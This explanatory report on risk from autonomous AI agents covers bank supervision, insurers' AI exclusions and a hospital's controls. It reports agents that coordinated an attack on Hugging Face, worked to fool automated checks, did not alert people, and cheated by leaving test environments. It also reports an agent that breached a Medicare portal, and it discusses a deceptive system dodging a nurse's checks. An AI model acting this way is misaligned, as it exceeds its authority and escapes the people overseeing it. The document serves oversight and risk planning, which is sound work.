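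Most agents that came across the messages joined in. The 1,200 were perhaps 6% or less of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single model. This is relevant to the problem of counting banks, because anyone who had treated these agents as hundreds of independent safeguards against one another would have been badly wrong.

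None of the agents alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered it, and they decided against it for reasons such as reporting not being their task. Agents worked hard to fool automated checks but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Much of this depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read most of the records. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, and they didn't have time to check the count of motives in detail. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, which is the most important question for anyone worried about catastrophe.

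Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. A bank's payments agent has those safeguards and no instructions to attack anything. But it will sometimes get an impossible task, such as settling a dispute when the record of the transaction no longer exists. The bank can test whether the agent would then look for a way around its limits.

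Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. Anthropic has reported agents that left their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

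The public body could not have prevented the breach by managing its own AI agents better, since the agent was someone else's. A hospital could likewise do everything right with the AI it buys and still be harmed by a developer's experiment. This weakens the idea that hospitals can leave misalignment out of their guidance because they don't build models. They may need to treat other organisations' agents as a threat, much as they do hackers.

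The delay also affects what anyone can infer from a lack of reported incidents. An Australian official who looked for such incidents in government systems from June to September would not have found this one. If people notice and report only half of all such incidents, ten years without a report cannot rule out a yearly chance as high as about 52%, instead of 26%. Nobody would overlook a national catastrophe, so this problem applies mainly to the small failures that might give warning of one.

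### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to learn from near misses. It takes real faults at reactors and estimates how likely each was to lead to core damage, given what else would have had to go wrong. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI, but the reasoning is still useful.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three things in the same year: many agents act together against their instructions, they have access to critical systems, and people fail to stop them in time. At the start of 2026, a sceptic might have put these at 5%, 10% and 1%, with each figure assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

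0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

After July, the first figure has to be close to 100%, which raises the result to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the incident should change some people's estimates more than others'. The sceptic's estimate has risen 20-fold, while someone who already assumed that agents would act together against instructions has learned little about the overall risk.

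The incident provides much less evidence about the other two steps. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it isn't a payment system or a power grid. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. Some of the agents that lost access noted the loss and waited for access to return. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, the attack was probably a "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. It is unclear how much of the containment was deliberate.

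Experts read the incident differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence and adds that it might be the last. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security staff, says the incident supports existing advice to isolate whatever runs code and watch the credentials that turn a small intrusion into a large one. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

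The two readings are compatible. SANS is right that a bank can defend itself against this attack with controls it should already have. Cotra is concerned with what more capable agents might do later, when those controls could be too weak. The July break-in is strong evidence that agents will knowingly exceed their authority and work together to do it. It doesn't show that they would resist a determined attempt to stop them, or that they could do damage on a national scale.

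### Would NIST's rule now admit misalignment?

Simple misalignment arguably already passed the evidence test in NIST's generative AI profile in 2024. The events of 2026 add a real victim, hundreds of agents acting together, and an independent investigation with about 1,300 detailed records. If NIST revised the profile under the same test, it would find it hard to justify leaving out a category for agents that knowingly exceed their authority.

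The profile's information security category doesn't fully fit the Hugging Face break-in. That category mostly concerns people who use AI to attack, and attackers who target AI, but no person intended this attack. One could still classify it there as a badly run security test, since OpenAI had told its agents to attack software, given many of them impossible exercises and removed some safeguards. But a bank that recorded such an attack only as a security incident would look for an outside enemy and might never ask how its own agent behaves when it can't finish a task.

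Catastrophic misalignment is harder to classify. If NIST asks only whether researchers have tested some of the steps towards the danger, loss of control already qualified in 2024. But a break-in that lasted days and killed nobody isn't enough if NIST wants evidence that the danger itself is real.

The rule worked acceptably for local misalignment because the harm at Hugging Face was limited and the company could repair it. People writing guidance now can learn from that incident, which might not be possible after a catastrophe.

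### How bank supervisors responded

Bank supervisors were worried about agents before the break-in became public in the second half of July. In June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about suppliers, client data and "kill switches" in routine examinations, according to The Daily Record (2026). On June 30 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. She also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. A week later the European Central Bank ordered banks, including the European units of four large American ones, to fix weaknesses in their defences against AI-related cyber threats by October 31, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks*.

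The incident therefore can't explain all the scrutiny that followed, though it seems to have broadened it. By October, three American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used Chinese-developed technology, and whether they used agents in their cyber defences. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. This account comes from six unnamed people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Some of them mentioned "rogue agents" and cyberattacks as possible threats to global financial stability.

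That phrase is about as close as the reporting comes to supervisors naming catastrophic misalignment. It overlaps with much of what that term means, but it was reported second-hand, and it is unclear whether any supervisor used it in a question to a bank. The specific questions were mostly about cyber and operational risk. CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says supervisors asked whether a bank sets clear limits on what its AI may do, how it monitors and approves the AI's actions, whether it can audit the AI's decisions, and whether it can shut the AI down quickly. Regulators were still mainly collecting information and had issued no new binding rules. The framework that the OCC published three weeks later was optional.

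These questions, like the OCC's ranking of AI uses, are useful whatever makes an agent misbehave. The cause matters more when a bank tests its controls. A bank that thinks only of attackers will check whether outsiders can take over its agent, but it may not check whether the agent will exceed its permissions on its own to finish a task, as happened in July.

Elected officials in the United States wanted to go further. In September, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, after federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

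In November, Barr warned that AI agents could speed up a bank run by moving customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. This could harm the whole financial system without any misalignment, because each agent would be doing what its owner wanted, which is to get the money out first. To prepare, a supervisor would need to know how many customers' agents might react the same way to the same news, and how quickly banks could slow the withdrawals.

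## Whether risk perceptions change safeguards

Bank supervisors asked harder questions about AI agents after the summer of 2026, but a change in how people see a risk reduces harm only if three things follow. Somebody has to write the concern into guidance, an organisation has to pay for a control because of that guidance, and the control has to work. If each step succeeded half the time, only one in eight changes in perception would prevent any harm.

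People can think a risk is too high but lack the power to reduce it. This may be true of many of the national security practitioners who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above the level they would accept. An organisation can also act without believing in the risk. For example, a bank might restrict a powerful agent because of the OCC's ranking.

### What happens when people worry more

Psychologists have tested the shortest version of this path, in which the same person forms the judgment and takes the precaution. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, combined experiments on individual health choices, such as whether to get vaccinated. Each experiment raised one group's sense of a risk, for example by making an illness seem likelier or more serious, and compared that group's later intentions or behaviour with a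 control group's. The effects are in standard deviations:

| | Intention | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Experiments that also strengthened people's belief that a precaution works and that they can take it | 0.98 | 0.45 |

If half the control group takes the precaution, an effect of 0.23 means about 59% of the other group takes it, and an effect of 0.45 means about 67% does. Sheeran and colleagues describe the direct effects of a heightened sense of risk as generally small. They included only experiments that had succeeded in heightening it, so a warning that fails to do so would have less effect.

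A patient who decides to get vaccinated needs only an appointment, while a hospital risk manager who wants a backup for an AI system needs a budget and agreement from several colleagues. This suggests that risk perceptions change behaviour less in organisations. But a manager who succeeds can set a rule that binds the whole hospital, so the effect could also be larger than the health figures.

The second row of the table is probably more useful to people who write guidance. A warning about loss of control would be more likely to change safeguards if it came with instructions for a shutdown drill that staff can finish in an afternoon.

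### Risks too small to think about

Howard Kunreuther spent much of his career studying why people don't insure themselves against disasters. The US government heavily subsidised flood insurance, but few people bought it. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes the surveys and laboratory experiments that he and others ran to find out why.

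In the laboratory, people preferred to insure against small, frequent losses and tended to turn down insurance against rare, large ones. They seemed to see insurance as an investment that pays off when they make a claim. Most homeowners expected no government aid after a flood, and most had apparently never considered how they would recover from one. Slovic and colleagues found this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and couldn't get on with their lives if they worried about every unlikely threat.

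Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that even a rational person might behave this way, because finding out how likely a rare event is takes time or money and is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds that cost. For example, a hospital manager could pay $50,000 for a study of how likely an AI supplier is to fail nationwide. If the manager sees a 10% chance that the study would lead to changes worth $200,000, its expected benefit is only $20,000. The manager sensibly doesn't commission it, and the hospital never learns how likely the failure is. A regulator that commissioned one study for 200 hospitals would spend $250 per hospital.

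Kunreuther and Pauly write in *Behavioral Economics of Multiperiod Insurance Purchasing Behavior* that many people consider insurance only after they have suffered a loss, and then may cancel it a few years later if they haven't made a claim. A survey by the Geneva Association (2025), an association of insurers, hints that losses also prompt interest in AI insurance. Firms that had already had serious AI incidents tended to report more interest in it, but they may simply face more risk than others. If organizations also drop safeguards after a few years without an incident, a hospital that started shutdown drills after the break-in at Hugging Face might end them by 2030.

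Most of this research is about households. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Kunreuther and the economist Geoffrey Heal argue that companies also fail to guard against rare, severe events. Kunreuther (2016) points out in *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events* that insurers and their regulators also tend to think intuitively and in the short term, because they too have little experience of catastrophes.

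In the laboratory, people became more interested in flood insurance when they thought about the risk over a longer period. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. The government eventually went beyond persuasion and made insurance a condition of federal funding for building in flood-prone areas.

### From guidance to a working control

The Institute for Security and Technology, which later ran the national security survey, held two exercises that simulated a loss of control. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the exercises revealed a gap in people's understanding of the consequences. The paper proposes a scale of warning levels, from 0 for no signs of trouble to 5 for a fundamental failure of the means of control. Officials could then agree on their responses before an incident frightens them.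 But the paper leaves concrete safeguards to later publications, so a government that adopted the scale would still have to decide what to do at each level.

Guidance can also change how people judge risks. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how complete it was. People rated it about as complete even when the researchers had removed half the causes, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better. Hospital staff who work from a list of AI risks are similarly unlikely to notice that it omits shared failures. Adding one line about shared failures could therefore help even if it persuaded nobody that they were likely.

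A written recommendation still needs funding, and boards may favour some kinds of protection over others for poor reasons. In another experiment, Slovic and colleagues told students about a vaccine that would cut their risk of disease from 20% to 10%. When told that the vaccine protected half of the people who took it, 40% said they would get vaccinated. When told that it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains, 57% said they would, although the overall benefit was identical. A hospital board might likewise prefer software that eliminates one named fault to a backup that halves the damage from every fault.

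Fire safety shows how guidance can become a control that people pay for. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, describes how private bodies write the country's model fire codes. Fire insurers founded the main body in 1896. The codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them. Governments almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly, so ignoring the codes costs money whether or not a building's owner worries about fire.

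The voluntary guidance from the OCC and the Financial Stability Board has no such pressure behind it. But *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the state has proposed requiring insurers that use AI in those areas to have a way to halt unauthorised actions by it. If Connecticut adopts the proposal, the off switch would become a legal requirement for these insurers instead of advice.

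Careful firms are probably more likely to apply for a certificate under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, so having one doesn't by itself show that a framework has changed a firm's practice. Insurers can't yet rely on such certificates either. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association's report that it is still a challenge to evaluate a firm's AI governance reliably. To learn what a framework does, researchers would have to compare changes in controls at firms that adopted it with changes at similar firms that didn't.

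A control may not reduce harm even if an organisation has paid for it. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have questioned whether having a person check an AI system's decisions works as a safeguard, and suggested that overall accountability matters more. OpenAI's repair in July 2026 lasted only a day before new agents were exchanging messages. But partial measures can work, as the half-finished sea defences at the Tokai nuclear plant did.

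### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers are a useful test of whether beliefs about rare losses change behaviour, because they price those losses for a living. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents firms in London's specialist insurance market, lists a systemic failure of automated vehicles among possible AI losses. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurer warns flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries and countries at once.

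If an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, the insurer's expected payout is $10 million a year, whether or not the firms' failures are related.

| | Typical year | Very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are unrelated | About $10 million | More than $21 million, less than once in 1,000 years |
| All the firms fail together | Nothing | $1 billion, once in 100 years |

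An insurer that collects a little over $10 million a year in premiums can survive the losses in the first row but not those in the second. The Geneva Association adds that harm from a malfunction in a health care system that uses generative AI could overwhelm ordinary insurance.

Many insurers have responded by seeking permission to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system that can "create content or responses" (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).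 That definition would include almost any agent that runs on a language model.

According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, WR Berkley, a large American insurer, proposed an even broader exclusion for any claim that results from any use of AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Approval allows insurers to exclude AI but doesn't require it. As of July, nobody knew how many insurers were using the exclusions, because most customers had not yet renewed their policies.

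The exclusions are only partly evidence that insurers worry about catastrophe, because they also have more ordinary concerns. According to CSIS, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. An insurer that excludes AI because of copyright claims and bad advice from chatbots may never have thought about misalignment. Still, the industry is taking shared failures seriously before a large one has happened, whereas most homeowners on flood plains didn't take floods seriously beforehand.

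### Does an exclusion reduce harm?

An exclusion shifts a loss from the insurer to someone else. Whether it also makes the loss less likely depends on how the customer responds.

In this example, a hospital's AI system causes an average of $200,000 a year in claims. A control that costs $30,000 a year would cut those claims by half, or $100,000. In the table, the insurer pays 90% of each claim when the policy covers AI.

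| Policy | Yearly benefit to the hospital | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Covers AI, same premium for everyone | $10,000 | No |
| Excludes AI | $100,000 | Yes |
| Covers AI, with a $60,000 discount for the control | $70,000 | Yes |

An exclusion can therefore reduce harm, because the hospital saves the full cost of every claim it prevents. But the hospital has to notice the exclusion, estimate its losses and find the money. Kunreuther's research suggests that many organisations won't do this for a rare loss. The discount gives the hospital a good reason to act while keeping most of its cover. The insurer also gains, because its claims fall by $90,000.

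An exclusion also gives a hospital no added incentive to prevent losses larger than its assets, because patients and taxpayers bear the rest. In a national failure, an exclusion therefore mostly shifts the cost away from insurers. This may help by keeping them solvent, so they can keep paying for fires and car crashes during the crisis.

CSIS argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", when they could instead cover customers who adopt good controls. It says that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. If so, exclusions would prevent some harm by keeping AI out of use, but would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying a broad exclusion could create "real confusion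 and uncertainty". Brokers earn their living by arranging cover, so Doyle has an interest in keeping it available. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, told Jergler that without them underwriters might refuse to cover a customer at all.

*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, includes a specimen exclusion for AI. It removes cover for claims that arise from the use of AI "by any person or entity", and for claims about a company's poor AI policies or training. An exclusion this broad does little to reward caution, because a hospital with an excellent backup would lose the same cover as one with none.

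Some insurers offer conditional cover. According to CSIS, the insurer Beazley asks customers about AI governance before covering them, and Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. The Geneva Association suggests that policies could require audits, outside certification and incident reports. But the limits on specialist AI policies reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

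The questions insurers ask also matter. Hopkins lists seven topics for an application form, including who checks the AI's output, what training staff get and how the firm protects the system from cyberattack. None covers who can switch the system off or how the firm would work without it. AI insurers could also repeat a weakness of cyber insurance. CSIS credits cyber insurers with shaping much of what companies do about security, but says the market never developed a proper way to verify companies' controls.

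CSIS notes that AI vendors also shift costs by capping their liability in contracts, which leaves the remaining risk with the organisations that deploy AI, and then with consumers. If a hospital's insurer excludes AI and its vendor caps liability, much of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who are least able to change the model.

### A hospital with one AI supplier

A hospital uses one supplier's AI agent to schedule operations and rank emergency patients by how urgently they need care. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model that many other hospitals also use.

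A risk committee that starts from past errors will see double-booked operating theatres and patients ranked too low. It might have a nurse recheck a sample of rankings, bar the agent from cancelling operations at short notice, and test each update before installing it. These are good controls, but they depend on the agent running and being mostly right, and on the supplier fixing whatever goes wrong.

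Now imagine that a fault in the model makes agents at dozens of hospitals misjudge urgency on the same morning, and the supplier withdraws the product for two weeks. Its helpline is jammed, and the neighbouring hospitals can't take extra patients because they have the same problem. A committee that planned for this would add five controls:

- a manual fallback, with printed schedules, paper triage forms and two drills a year
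- revocable permissions, so that the hospital can cut the agent off from one system at a time without the supplier's help
- authority to stop the agent, held by someone on every shift
- a second supplier, whose agent can take over
- incident reports to the developer.

The figures below are invented. The hospital has two eight-hour outages a year, each costing $60,000 in overtime and cancelled operations. Once a year the agent also makes a mistake, such as wrongly cancelling a day's operations, that costs $50,000.

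| Control | Yearly cost | Yearly saving from ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Revocable permissions | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Authority to stop the agent | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Second supplier | $250,000 | $30,000 |
| Incident reports | $8,000 | $200 |

The fallback cuts the cost of each outage from $60,000 to $20,000, and the second supplier cuts it further, to $5,000. Revocable permissions and the authority to stop reduce the damage from the wrongly cancelled operations.

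On these figures, ordinary failures alone justify the first three controls. Planning for the rare failure mostly changes their design. The hospital can postpone operations during an eight-hour outage, but over two weeks it has to perform most of them, so staff need to practise scheduling by hand. The drill should also assume that no outside help is available, and the instructions for stopping the agent shouldn't be stored in a system the agent can change.

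The second supplier is the control for which beliefs about rare failures matter most. It costs $220,000 a year more than it saves in ordinary outages. Suppose a two-week shared failure would cost the hospital $5 million even with the manual fallback, and a second supplier would save $4 million of that. The control pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a failure, *p*, is at least

p = $220,000 / $4,000,000 = 5.5%

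or about once in 18 years. But the second supplier's agent might run on the same model. If there is a 50% chance that it would fail too, the expected saving falls to $2 million and the required chance doubles to 11%. The hospital should therefore find out which model each product uses before it signs a second contract. It may decide that a better manual fallback is a cheaper way to prepare.

Incident reports cost the hospital $8,000 in staff time and save it only $200, because most of the benefit goes to others. If the reports save $200 at each of 200 hospitals, they save $40,000 in total and are well worth writing, but no single hospital has much reason to do so. A contract or a regulator could require them. CSIS recommends a national AI incident database at NIST, modelled on American aviation's safety reporting system, and thinks it would be the cheapest of its proposals. The data would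 also help insurers set prices.

None of the five controls would stop a developer from training a model with a hidden aim or releasing one with a serious flaw. The hospital's reports might alert the developer, but they can't make it act. Revoking permissions wouldn't stop an agent the hospital never installed, like the one that breached the Medicare portal in Australia. The manual fallback would still help if such an agent disabled the hospital's systems.

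The controls also start working only when somebody notices a problem, and by then some patients may have waited too long. Suppose a nurse independently ranks 50 patients a day and compares the results with the agent's. If a fault misplaces 20% of patients, the nurse is almost certain to see a case on the first day. If it misplaces 2%, the chance is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

and one odd ranking might not seem worth reporting. A deceptive system could be harder to catch if it knew which patients the nurse would check, so the hospital should choose them at random after the agent has ranked everyone.
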